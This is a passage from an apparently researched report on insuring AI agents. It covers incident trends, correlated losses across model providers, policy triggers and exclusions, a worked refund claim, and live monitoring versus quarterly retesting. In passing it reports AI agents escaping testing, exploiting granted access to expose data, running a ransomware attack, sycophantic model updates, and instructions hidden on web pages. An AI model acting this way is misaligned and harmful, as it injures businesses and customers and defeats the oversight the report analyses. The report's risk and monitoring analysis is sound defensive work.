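The incident index is an average of four series: reports in a public database of AI incidents, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits over generative AI. The usage index is an average of five: the number of people using Google's Gemini, the number using ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on direct access to models, which counts double. AIUC scaled each series to its 2023 value, where it had one, before averaging. By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index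 was 19.3 times its starting level.

AIUC then recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, and without each pair of series. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the public database and the lawsuits, and AIUC attributes it to missing data from 2023. These results are good evidence that no single series produced the decline, but the method can't correct for problems that most of the series share.

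The report's appendix describes those problems. There are only three yearly data points. The incident index combines actual harm, misuse that a company blocked, and allegations in lawsuits. Most of the usage is by consumers, while the insurance is for businesses, which have strong reasons not to disclose failures. The public database depends heavily on news coverage, and its compilers probably miss a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. Counting blocked misuse as incidents may make the improvement look smaller than it is.

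For OpenAI alone, moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. The full index fell by more than half in an average year. AIUC suggests that OpenAI found more violations because it looked harder, which is plausible, but the gap between the two declines is a reason to treat the 80% as a rough indication of direction.

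Even if the full index is right, total claims could still grow. A business whose usage rises by 350% while its failure rate falls by 56% will have about twice as many failures. An insurer that based last year's premium on revenue would collect about half of what it needs, which is another argument for pricing by usage.

Meanwhile, the largest losses seem to be growing. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt C$812. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in its AI search summaries. That is only the amount demanded, and the case concerns search summaries rather than an agent. Trout and colleagues expect that wrongful death suits against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions. PYMNTS also reports that some people in the industry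 call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, which AIUC does sell. Still, an agent that can move money can lose more than a chatbot can, and companies are giving agents larger jobs.

Heavy-tailed losses, where a few enormous losses make up most of the total, are the danger for an insurer. If two sets of policies have the same expected loss, the one with the heavier tail needs far more capital behind it. Rune Kvist of AIUC said on The Cognitive Revolution that "no one knows" what the tail looks like for AI, because the largest losses haven't happened yet.

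Xu and colleagues add a separate charge for extreme losses, based on the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes. In their simulation, accurate prices for each task were not enough to keep the insurer solvent. With a large charge for extreme losses, premiums covered the year's claims and costs 79.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% when the insurer undercharged for them. A real insurer could also draw on capital and reinsurance, so it would survive more often than this. The higher price also drove some customers away. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, also adds a charge for extreme losses to the expected loss and expenses.

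### One fault and a thousand claims

Insurance works best when one customer's loss is unrelated to another's. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $3 million. Fewer than one year in 100 will have more than 18 claims. Premiums of $16.7 million, with 60% set aside for claims, will cover nearly every year, and modest reserves will cover the rest.

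Now suppose one shared fault causes all the losses. Each policy still has a 1% chance of a claim, and the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year. But it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion, or 60 years of premiums, in the remaining year. The standard deviation of its annual losses is about $100 million.

Most real portfolios will fall between these two cases, and even a small shared risk makes total losses much more variable. If each policy has a 0.9% chance of a loss of its own and a 0.1% chance of one from the shared fault, the expected total hardly changes, but the standard deviation rises to about $31 million, ten times the figure for independent losses. Selling more policies doesn't help much when they share a fault. With 4,000 independent policies, the standard deviation falls from 31% of the expected loss to 16%. But if a single fault causes every loss,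 it stays at about ten times the expected loss however many policies the insurer sells, which is the general result that Xu and colleagues prove.

Testing the agents one at a time can't distinguish these portfolios, because it doesn't show whether the failures will come in the same week. In each portfolio, a tester who examines all 1,000 agents will find the same 1% risk per agent, and accurate reports will add up to the same $10 million.

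The three model providers that serve over 80% of deployments are the most obvious places for a shared fault to arise. Trout and colleagues name them as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An earlier survey by Menlo Ventures (2025) put their shares of business usage at 32%, 25% and 20%, or 77% together. The ranking is open to doubt because, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025), Menlo surveyed only 150 technical decision-makers and is a large investor in Anthropic, but the concentration is hard to dispute. If the insurer's 1,000 customers are split in the same proportions, a faulty update from the largest provider could affect 320 of them and cause a loss of $320 million.

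Many businesses use more than one provider. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* cites data on about 1,000 companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least roughly 40% used both. Trout and colleagues say that most developers keep a backup with a second provider, which should limit the damage from an outage. A backup helps less when the model keeps responding but gives wrong answers. ChatGPT kept working during the five days of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a backup that starts only when a model stops responding would not have been used.

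Spreading customers across AI providers may also reduce risk less than it seems to. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports a warning from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even where providers differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar training methods.

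*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether agreement between models looks excessive depends heavily on how much the researcher expected. Some agreement is inevitable because most models get hard questions wrong. An insurer has less need to settle how much is excessive, since it loses the same amount whether similar training or a hard task made two agents fail together. The timing of failures matters more to the insurer. If every retailer's agent misreads the same unusual refund request, but customers make that request at random times through the year, the claims will be spread out too. Claims accumulate when something triggers the weakness everywhere at once, such as a new consumer law that all the models misunderstand.

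An attacker can do the same on purpose. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, describe what the security firm Sysdig believes was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent got in through passwords that nobody had changed and a flaw that already had a patch. Such weaknesses are common, and an attacker could send copies of the agent to thousands of companies for little more than the cost of running it.

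Trout and colleagues list several other common causes. Three companies provide about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on, and a widely used business application could pass one bad setting to all its customers. A court ruling that made it twice as easy to sue over an agent's mistakes might double the share of failures that become claims on every policy, even though the agents' test scores would not change.

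An insurer could find some of these connections by recording which model version, cloud provider and main tools each customer's agent uses. It could then add up how much it would lose if any one of them failed. Testers can also run the same scenarios on many agents and look for agents that fail the same ones. AIUC is well placed to do this because it tests agents from many vendors. These methods wouldn't reveal a fault in next month's update, but they would show how many policies such a fault could affect.

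A multiplier is an awkward way to charge for this risk. Under Trout and colleagues' formula, a vendor that halves its agent's failure rate also halves its accumulation charge, although a bad update from the model provider might do it just as much damage as before. Adding a separate charge to the premium avoids this problem, but that charge can be very large. To be sure of paying $1 billion, the insurer needs $1 billion in capital or reinsurance. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer pays $80 million a year, or $80,000 per policy, on top of a premium of about $16,700. Few customers would pay that, which helps explain why insurers currently prefer exclusions and low limits.

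## What the policy pays for, excludes and makes conditional

The wording of a policy determines when the insurer must pay. Performance cover pays when the agent's measured error rate exceeds an agreed level, while liability cover pays when somebody the agent has harmed makes a claim. Test results can directly support the price of performance cover. They are weaker evidence about liability claims, which also depend on how customers use the agent, what the law makes the business pay and how large the loss is.

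### Paying for errors or for harm

Suppose the vendor guarantees the furniture retailer that no more than 1% of the agent's answers about returns will be wrong. Each quarter, reviewers check 10,000 answers, and an insurer pays the retailer $200,000 if more than 100 are wrong. If the true error rate is 0.8%, the count will still exceed 100 by chance in about 1% of quarters, so the insurer's expected cost is less than $3,000 a quarter. If the true rate is 1.2%, the insurer will pay in about 96% of quarters, and its expected cost is over $190,000 a quarter.

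The insurer therefore needs a precise estimate of the error rate. If the agent gave 40 wrong answers in 5,000 tests, the estimate is 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 1.1%. At 1.1%, the insurer would pay in about four quarters out of five. It can pay for more tests or insist on a looser guarantee, such as an error rate of 2%, which is safer for the insurer but worth less to the retailer.

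The rate can also change after testing. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes, from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes. A sale of made-to-measure sofas would cause covariate shift, and a new returns policy would cause concept drift.

A performance cover can also fail to pay for a serious loss. Suppose the agent answers 100,000 questions about returns in a quarter and normally gets 0.5% of them wrong. If it also misleads 200 sofa buyers one weekend, its error rate for the quarter rises to only 0.7%. The retailer loses $600,000 and receives nothing, because the agent still met its guaranteed error rate. A liability cover could pay for that loss regardless of the agent's average, but it would pay nothing for a thousand wrong answers that nobody acted on.

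### The products on sale

*aiSure*, from the German reinsurer Munich Re, offers both kinds of cover. For vendors, it backs a guarantee of their model's performance and funds the compensation if the model falls short. For companies that use AI, it covers their own losses from errors, for example when the error rate of a carmaker's quality-control model drifts above an agreed limit. Separate liability insurance covers lawsuits over matters such as discrimination or copyright.

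According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company first examines how the client builds, updates and monitors the model. It then uses historical performance data to estimate how often the model will underperform. In a version sold through Mosaic Insurance, the performance threshold is set for each client based on the guarantee that client gave its own customer, The Royal Gazette reports. The insurer then uses measured data to settle the claim without a lengthy investigation, according to Reinsurance News. Most of Munich Re's published examples are models that make one kind of prediction, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. Checking whether such a prediction was right is usually easier than establishing whether an agent's reply implied a refund.

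Armilla, a Toronto managing general agent, sells a liability policy on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists claims over false outputs, agents' wrong decisions, leaked data and damaged property. In one example, much like the sofa case, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist and customers bring a class action. In another, a purchasing agent falls below an agreed accuracy level and its clients claim their extra costs, so the example combines a performance measure with a liability claim. These are summaries, and Armilla says cover depends on the wording it issues.

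Armilla also sells a performance warranty, and One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024) lists a sample of its terms. The buyer of a model can claim if it falls short of the performance and fairness measures in Armilla's assessment, but must first give the vendor time to fix it. There is no deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays. The premium is 3% to 5% of the model's subscription price, and the buyer can recover at most the model's annual cost. For the retailer's $60,000 agent, the premium would be $1,800 to $3,000, and the warranty would cover at most $60,000 of a $600,000 loss.

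The sample policy excludes many of the ways an agent in use can depart from its tests, including attacks, uses outside the assessed purpose, data less accurate or complete than the assessed data, and vendor changes that alter the model's performance. These terms leave the buyer with much of the uncertainty that testing couldn't remove, though an insurer has good reason to warrant only what it examined. The terms are more than two years old, and current ones may differ.

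Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that the policy backed by AIUC covers vendors and their customers if an agent fails. Fortune's examples include a sales agent that exposes personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. Why You Should Join, a newsletter for job seekers, adds defamatory outputs and faulty tool actions. The policy wording is not public, so an outsider can't check what triggers a payout, how large the deductible is or what is excluded. Insurers offer the cover to companies that have earned the certificate, Kvist said when ElevenLabs bought its policy.

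A retailer whose vendor has such a policy should ask whether the policy also covers the retailer. If it covers only the vendor's liability, and the vendor's contract caps that liability at $60,000, the insurer owes at most $60,000 for the sofas, even if the policy limit is $50 million.

Cowbell, a cyber insurer, announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses in November 2026. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes it as covering cases that standard cyber and general liability policies do not. It goes on sale on 1 January 2027. An "AI Incident" triggers the cover, and the term includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing inaccurate outputs. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* lists first-party losses,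 including misdirected payments and runaway AI usage charges, as well as claims by outsiders over discrimination or injury. The article mentions no limit, exclusions or required tests.

Harbor plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

The table compares the other products. Munich Re's higher limit comes from a spokesman quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and AIUC's comes from its launch publicity. Armilla (2026) says each of its liability policies includes an independent certification of the AI system.

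| Product | Trigger | Advertised limit | Exclusions | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure | Errors beyond an agreed level, or a lawsuit under the liability cover | $50 million, or €15 million through Mosaic | None listed on the product pages | Review of the model's development and past performance |
| Armilla liability policy | An outsider's claim over an AI failure | $25 million per policyholder and $5 million per model | Full wording not public | Technical review and certification |
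| Armilla warranty, 2024 sample | Performance below the assessed level | Annual cost of the model | Vendor's changes, attacks, and data or uses that differ from the assessment | Assessment costing $10,000 to $20,000 |
| AIUC-backed policy | Failure of the agent, exact wording not public | $50 million | Not public | AIUC-1 certification |

In May 2026, PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reported coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million across the market, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times the current limits. The biggest AI developers would already buy billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Hindustan Times that no such cover exists.

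### Exclusions in older policies

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that many American insurers use. Since January 2026, they have been able to add its exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three forms:

- **CG 40 47** excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
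- **CG 40 48** excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

These forms would make little difference to the sofa claims, because the customers lost money and general liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage. The forms would matter more if the agent told a customer to attach a wardrobe to the wall with the wrong screws and it fell on somebody.

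For bad advice, the exclusions in professional liability policies matter more, and some are much broader. According to National Law Review, insurers have introduced "absolute" AI exclusions in some professional liability policies and in some that protect directors. These exclusions can remove cover for any liability that arises from using or developing AI, or from breaking the company's own rules on AI. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports research by the broker Willis, which found that during 2025 professional liability insurers moved from not mentioning AI to adding explicit terms or absolute exclusions. Some insurers, such as CFC, instead added wording that explicitly covers AI losses.

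Trout and colleagues report that W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions of their own, and that American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* warns that because each insurer changes each type of policy separately, a business can hold several policies, none of which covers a particular loss.

Disputes will also arise over what counts as AI. The Insurance Services Office defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues point out that this definition includes both a chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that acts. It probably doesn't include a chatbot that looks up stored answers, as Air Canada's may have done, so an insurer would need to know how the system worked before it could refuse a claim. It is also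 unclear how much AI has to contribute to a loss. If an employee copies a wrong delivery date from an agent's draft, the loss has both a human and an AI cause. Armilla advises businesses to ask whether their policy defines "caused by AI" or leaves the insurer to decide after the loss.

### Failures of the model provider

Even a policy written for AI may exclude failures of the foundation model. Trout and colleagues give hallucinations, outages and defects in the model as examples, and call such exclusions the most workable way for insurers to limit accumulation risk today.

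If read broadly, an exclusion for the model's hallucinations would remove most of the cover a retailer wants. The foundation model writes the agent's answers, so nearly every false answer is partly the model's failure. A narrower exclusion could apply only to faults that affect many of the model provider's customers at once, which insurers fear most. The retailer would then still be covered for errors specific to its own agent.

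Applying either version requires evidence of the cause. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that, without proper technical logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's hallucination from a mistake in the agent's configuration. If the vendor kept no such logs, the exclusion only postpones the dispute from when the policy is drafted to when a claim is handled.

### Cyber policies after the incidents of 2026

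Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from 28 August, found that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies after the escapes from testing at OpenAI and other developers. Most were clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said its cyber policy still covers losses if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some executives were discussing exclusions for losses that a single model or platform causes at many companies, and for losses from an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

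Cyber policies often cover "unauthorised access", but an AI agent can cause a loss while using access it was given. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to repair security weaknesses, and the agent exploits one and exposes customer data, with no outsider involved. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) concludes that a cyber policy may still cover a recognised event such as a data breach, but a bad decision within the agent's authority may belong under professional liability or crime insurance. The law firm advises companies to check whether their cover depends on an outside attacker, malicious intent or unauthorised credentials.

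The victim of an escaped agent is better placed to claim on insurance than the company that ran it. According to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is behind it, and AI exclusions are not yet common. The operator's own cyber policy may not cover an attack on someone else unless it includes "system failure" and the facts fit that definition. Its professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act by the operator, which a claimant may struggle to show if the agent acted on its own.

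The insurer Chubb notes that one AI incident may trigger cyber, crime, professional and general liability policies together. This can help a business with a large loss, but it also gives each insurer a reason to argue that another should pay. The sofa case involves no intrusion, leak or interruption, so a cyber policy is unlikely to cover it.

### The certificate as a contract term

An insurer can make certification a condition of cover, so that it pays only while the agent's certificate is valid. According to Fin, an AIUC-1 certificate stays valid only if the quarterly technical tests continue. If a vendor misses its May test and the agent gives bad advice in June, the insurer could refuse the claim even if the agent had not changed. The policy's wording and the governing law determine whether it may refuse when the lapse had no connection with the loss.

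A certificate can also enter the contract as a representation, a statement of fact that the insurer relies on in agreeing to the policy. Suppose the retailer writes on its application that its agent "is AIUC-1 certified", when only the platform it built the agent on is certified. The insurer might be able to void the whole policy and refuse even claims unrelated to the mistake. Trout and colleagues observe that companies often answer insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, sometimes through honest misunderstanding. A careful applicant would attach the certificate and its scope instead of summarising them.

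Trout and colleagues say one benefit of the certificate is that insurers can use it to refuse claims. They compare it with the security standard ISO 27001, where a lapsed or misrepresented certificate can lead to a dispute over a cyber claim. This protection lets an insurer approve a policy faster, but it also gives the insurer another possible reason to deny cover that the certificate helped the policyholder get.

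Model changes need their own clause, because a certificate can remain valid after the provider has replaced the model that was tested. The policy could end cover at once, continue it until the next quarterly test, or require the policyholder to report the change within a set time. The last option works only if somebody tells the policyholder, so a retailer should require its vendor to pass on notice of every model change. It should also ask the insurer to count the reporting period from when the retailer learns of the change.

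### A claim from start to finish

Suppose the furniture retailer's vendor holds an AIUC-1 certificate for the agent, and the retailer buys its own liability policy. The policy is invented, with these terms:

- The insurer covers claims that customers make during the policy year for financial loss caused by the agent's false statements.
- Cover applies to the certified agent, and the retailer must report a new foundation model within 30 days.
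- The policy excludes losses caused by a failure of the foundation model.
- The deductible is $25,000 per claim and the limit is $1 million a year. Claims with the same cause count as one.

The policy and the certificate both start on 1 March, and the agent passes its quarterly test on 20 May. On 1 June the provider updates the foundation model, and the vendor tells the retailer. Over a weekend two weeks later, the agent tells 200 customers that they can return made-to-measure sofas within 60 days. In July, a lawyer for the customers demands their money back. With the insurer's consent, the retailer settles for $600,000 and spends $40,000 on legal fees. The vendor pays its contractual maximum of $60,000, which leaves a loss of $580,000.

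**Trigger.** The trigger is met because the customers lost money by relying on a false statement and claimed during the policy year. If the retailer had refunded everybody before telling the insurer, the insurer could have called the payments voluntary. The insurer might still argue that a refund only returns the price of a sofa and is not a loss. The retailer can reply that the returned sofas are almost worthless, but a policy that names refunds would be safer. Armilla's chatbot illustration suggests that its policy can cover them.

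**Scope.** The agent is still covered. Its certificate remains valid, though the May test examined the old model. The bad advice came within the 30 days allowed for reporting the update, and the retailer reports the update on day 20. A policy that named the old model version would not have covered the claim. If the policy used wording like that of Armilla's 2024 warranty, which excludes performance changes made by the vendor, the parties could dispute whether the provider's update counts as such a change.

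**Exclusion.** The insurer blames the new model and refuses to pay. The vendor's logs show that the agent retrieved the correct returns policy and then contradicted it. They also show that the vendor's filter, which should have blocked the reply, had checked nothing since 1 June because the new model formats its answers differently.

The vendor asks each version the same 1,000 questions about returns. The old model with its working filter gives 1 wrong answer, the new model with the broken filter gives 90, and the new model with a repaired filter gives 2. This is strong evidence that a working filter would have prevented most of the loss. The insurer accepts that the vendor's configuration was the main cause and stops relying on the exclusion. A stricter policy could exclude any loss the foundation model contributed to, and the insurer could then have used these logs to show that the exclusion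 applied.

**Deductible and limit.** All 200 complaints have the same cause, so the retailer pays one deductible of $25,000. The insurer pays the remaining $555,000, which is below the limit.

Small changes in the wording would have produced very different results:

| Policy wording | Insurer pays | Retailer pays | Vendor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $555,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 |
| Lower limit of $250,000 for hallucinations | $250,000 | $330,000 | $60,000 |
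| Each customer's complaint counts as a separate claim | $0 | $580,000 | $60,000 |
| Cover only for the old model version | $0 | $580,000 | $60,000 |
| Exclusion of any loss to which the foundation model contributed | $0 | $580,000 | $60,000 |

Insurers often set lower limits for particular losses when they add AI cover to an existing policy. The aggregation clause determines when several losses count as one, and the row on separate claims shows its effect. In that row, each customer's claim costs the retailer $2,900 after the vendor's payment. This is below the $25,000 deductible, so the insurer would owe nothing on any of the claims.

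Insurers and policyholders have long fought over such clauses. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest AI policies should specify what links losses, such as whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss. For the retailer, the clause should also address repeated false answers that follow a single model update.

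## Retesting and monitoring once the agent is in use

In the sofa claim, the agent passed its quarterly test on 20 May, and the next one wasn't due until August. The vendor's filter stopped checking replies on 1 June, and the agent misled 200 customers two weeks later. If the filter normally blocked a few replies a day, the number of blocked replies would have dropped to zero on 1 June, and anyone watching it could have found the fault before the agent misled those customers.

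An agent can be certified under AIUC-1 even if nobody samples its everyday answers. The standard requires outside tests every three months and monitoring for attacks (B002) and for actions beyond the agent's limits (B006). But AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, describes ongoing monitoring of the agent's outputs (C008) as optional.

### What to watch and when to test again

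The table lists what a deployer or vendor should watch once cover begins. Most of the triggers in the last column follow the list of material changes that AIUC proposed to the Board.

| Watch | Record | Test again at once after |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Exact version and safety settings | Any change |
| Instructions and filters | Every edit, with its date and author | An edit that affects what the agent may promise, pay or disclose |
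| Tools and data sources | Everything the agent can use or read | A new tool, or a new source that outsiders can write to |
| Permissions | Limits on payments and data, and approval steps | A higher limit or the removal of an approval step |
| Volume | Conversations per day, by subject and language | A new country, language or kind of customer |
| Complaints | Wrong answers that customers report | Several complaints with the same cause |
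| Near misses | Failures that a safeguard or an employee stopped | A kind of failure that the tests never included |
| Logs | Gaps, and the number of replies each filter blocks | A gap, or a count that suddenly changes |

Near misses are especially useful as warnings of rare losses. If the agent tries to refund $5,000 and the payment system rejects the refund, the retailer loses nothing but learns that only the limit prevented a loss. If a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 such attempts, the retailer will usually have a near miss before its first loss.

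When an agent's usage grows but nothing else changes, repricing the policy matters more than retesting the agent. Trout and colleagues report that, in the experience of AIUC's partners, usage tends to jump when a company moves an agent from a pilot to full use. An insurer that set the premium during the pilot could be charging far too little a month later.

Not every change requires the full set of tests. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment where the vendor can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. AI Assurance Lab's *reports remediation and reassessment* says that the lab decides between a limited and a full reassessment, then confirms its decision and the fee in writing. If the retailer starts accepting made-to-measure sofas within 14 days, testers can rerun the scenarios about returns and a sample of the others. A new foundation model requires the full set, because the model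 writes every answer.

A draft requirement from HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, would make companies document, test and approve each model change before using it, and read the provider's release notes. This doesn't help with updates the provider never announces, such as the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Running a small fixed set of questions every night can catch some of those. In the sofa case, the new model with the broken filter gave 90 wrong answers to 1,000 questions about returns. Asking it 30 such questions on the night of 1 June would have had a 94% chance of producing at least one wrong answer.

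Brundage and colleagues would go further for developers of the largest models, automatically suspending a certificate after a material change until somebody reviews it. They acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on which changes should count as material. The threshold matters because a certificate that lapses whenever someone edits a sentence in the agent's instructions would give the retailer a reason to stop improving them or to stop reporting the edits.

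### Quarterly tests compared with live monitoring

The retail chain's agent handles 2 million conversations a year, or about 5,480 a day. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it has five or six serious failures a day. If an update on the day after a quarterly test raises the rate to 0.3%, the agent has 11 more serious failures a day, or about 990 more in the 90 days before the next test.

The next test will probably reveal the change. In 5,000 cases, the testers should expect about 15 failures instead of 5. If they investigate whenever they find ten or more, they have a 93% chance of noticing the rise and a 3% chance of a false alarm. A rise to 0.15% is much harder to detect because it produces only seven or eight failures on average. Using the same rule, the testers would miss it almost four times out of five, while the agent fails about 250 more times a quarter. They would need about 29,000 cases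 to have an 80% chance of catching that smaller rise with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

In live monitoring, a program or a person checks real conversations soon after they happen. Suppose a monitor detects 30% of serious failures (an invented figure) and a reviewer confirms each one. It would report 1.6 failures a day before the update and 4.9 after it. Over three days, that is about 5 failures at the old rate and 15 at the new one, which is the same evidence the retest provides. By then the update would have caused 33 extra failures instead of 990.

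| Share of failures the monitor recognises | Days to match a retest of 5,000 cases | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 30% | 3 | 33 |
| 10% | 9 | 100 |
| 3% | 30 | 330 |
| 1% | 91 | 1,000 |

A monitor that recognises 1% of failures is no faster than the quarterly test. One that recognises 30% would also have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise to 0.15% within about 17 days.

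The speed of monitoring also depends on the number of conversations. A retailer with 20,000 conversations a year has only about 55 a day, so the monitor that took three days at the large chain would take about 300 days there. The quarterly test is faster for this retailer, and a test right after each change is faster still.

These figures assume that somebody reads the conversations the monitor flags. If the monitor also flags 0.5% of good conversations, that adds 27 false flags a day, which one person can check. If nobody checks the flags and the vendor watches only the total, it would see a rise from 29 flags a day to 32 after the update, and would need about a month to distinguish that rise from chance.

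The larger problem is that the 30% is an average over the kinds of failure the monitor was built to find. An update may cause a new kind of failure that the monitor never recognises. Trout and colleagues note that agents often fail silently, giving plausible but wrong answers while appearing to work normally. A monitor that searches for leaked addresses and abusive language would have flagged nothing during the sofa weekend. The vendor can estimate the detection rate for each kind of failure by running the monitor on transcripts of known failures from earlier tests.

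### From manual tests to data from providers

Trout and colleagues expect AI insurance to mature in two stages, as they say cyber insurance did. The first stage consists of frequent manual checks modelled on AIUC-1, with a full audit every year, new tests about every quarter and regular revisions of the standard. Each audit could have two rounds, with time for repairs between them. Policyholders that fix the problems would keep their certificate and terms, while the others would face a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal.

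The paper describes this work as labour-intensive but presents it as a way for insurers to learn which safeguards reduce losses, which tests predict claims and which uses of agents are risky. Insurers would need that knowledge to interpret the data from the second stage.

In that second stage, cloud companies and foundation model providers would supply usage data directly, because they already hold much of what an insurer needs. The proposed data include:

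- the model version in use
- whether the provider's content filter is on, and how often it blocks a request
- how often the agent makes payments, runs code or changes outside systems
- whether steps that need human approval actually trigger
- a summary of the subjects of the agent's answers, with individual users removed

The last item could show that a customer support agent has started giving financial advice, which its tests may never have covered. Trout and colleagues expect manual audits to continue for high-risk and unusual agents, while the cheaper data would make it worthwhile to insure many smaller firms.

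Most of this data shows that something has changed rather than that an answer was wrong. In the sofa case, the provider could have reported the new model version on 1 June, but its figures would not have shown the vendor's broken filter. The data would therefore be most useful for deciding when to test again.

The paper cites cyber insurance as evidence that continuous involvement helps. The best quarter of cyber insurers paid out an average of 29% of premiums in claims, more than 20 percentage points below the market. But the insurers were ranked by that same ratio, so the best quarter was bound to look good. The paper also cites a German survey in which insured companies' cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years, against 250% across the economy. Insurers may have helped, or the companies that bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

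### Cost, privacy and evidence against the policyholder

If checking a conversation costs 2 cents, another invented figure, monitoring all of the chain's traffic costs $40,000 a year. Under the earlier assumptions (0.5% of failures become claims, at $20,000 each), 990 extra failures cost about $99,000. But an update can come at any point in the quarter, so on average it would go unnoticed for 45 days and cost about $49,000. Catching one such update a year would save barely more than the monitor costs, before counting the time staff spend reading flags. Rerunning 5,000 automated tests on the day of the update costs about $1,000, at 20 cents each. The chain should test every change it knows about, and could monitor a random third of its conversations to catch the rest. That monitoring costs about $13,000 a year and lowers the detection rate to 10%, which is still enough to find the larger rise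 in nine days.

Sending transcripts to an insurer raises serious privacy concerns, since they contain customers' addresses, payment problems and sometimes medical details. The insurer can do routine monitoring with counts and version numbers, and ask for transcripts only when it investigates a claim. AIUC advises against relying on the model's written reasoning, which can expose confidential information and may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. It recommends recording inputs, outputs, tool calls, permissions, human approvals and consequences.

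Deployers also object that the data can be used against them, which is harder to answer. If the chain's dashboard showed a rise in failures on 3 June and the chain kept the agent running until 20 June, the insurer may cite the dashboard to refuse a claim, and a customer's lawyer may use it to prove negligence. A chain with no dashboard would have left no such record. According to Trout and colleagues, companies with cyber insurance have suppressed the findings of investigations for this reason, sometimes with their insurers' help.

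An insurer could reduce the problem by promising in the policy not to use a promptly reported near miss to deny cover. That promise wouldn't bind a customer's lawyer, and the policyholder might still expect a higher premium at renewal. Trout and colleagues conclude that governments will have to require some disclosure, because companies won't voluntarily report near misses that could damage their reputation.

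### What should happen after an incident

Once someone has stopped the agent or restored an earlier version, the next step is to copy the logs before anyone repairs the fault. Evidence outside the company needs saving too. If an attacker hid instructions on a web page that the agent read, the page may be gone the next day.

Investigators then look for the cause. Trout and colleagues recommend separating faults in the system, circumstances that set off the failure, and the agent's own errors in observing, reasoning or acting. They also recommend examining the company's decisions. In the sofa case, the agent contradicted a policy it had just read, the new model's format disabled the filter, and the vendor had set no alert for when the filter stopped working. If investigators reported only that "the agent hallucinated", the vendor might go back to the old model, and the filter would break again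 at the next update.

The findings should become new tests. In the sofa case, the vendor could plant a false reply after every model update and check that the filter blocks it. The outside testers could add new scenarios about returns to their hidden set and run the planted reply against other vendors' filters.

The insurer should change the premium where the incident showed its estimate was wrong. With the filter repaired, the new model gave 2 wrong answers in 1,000 and the old one gave 1, a difference too small to justify a new price. But if the insurer had assumed the vendor would notice a broken filter within a day, and the vendor took two weeks, the insurer underestimated how large a single loss could grow. It could charge more until the vendor installs an alert and shows that it works.

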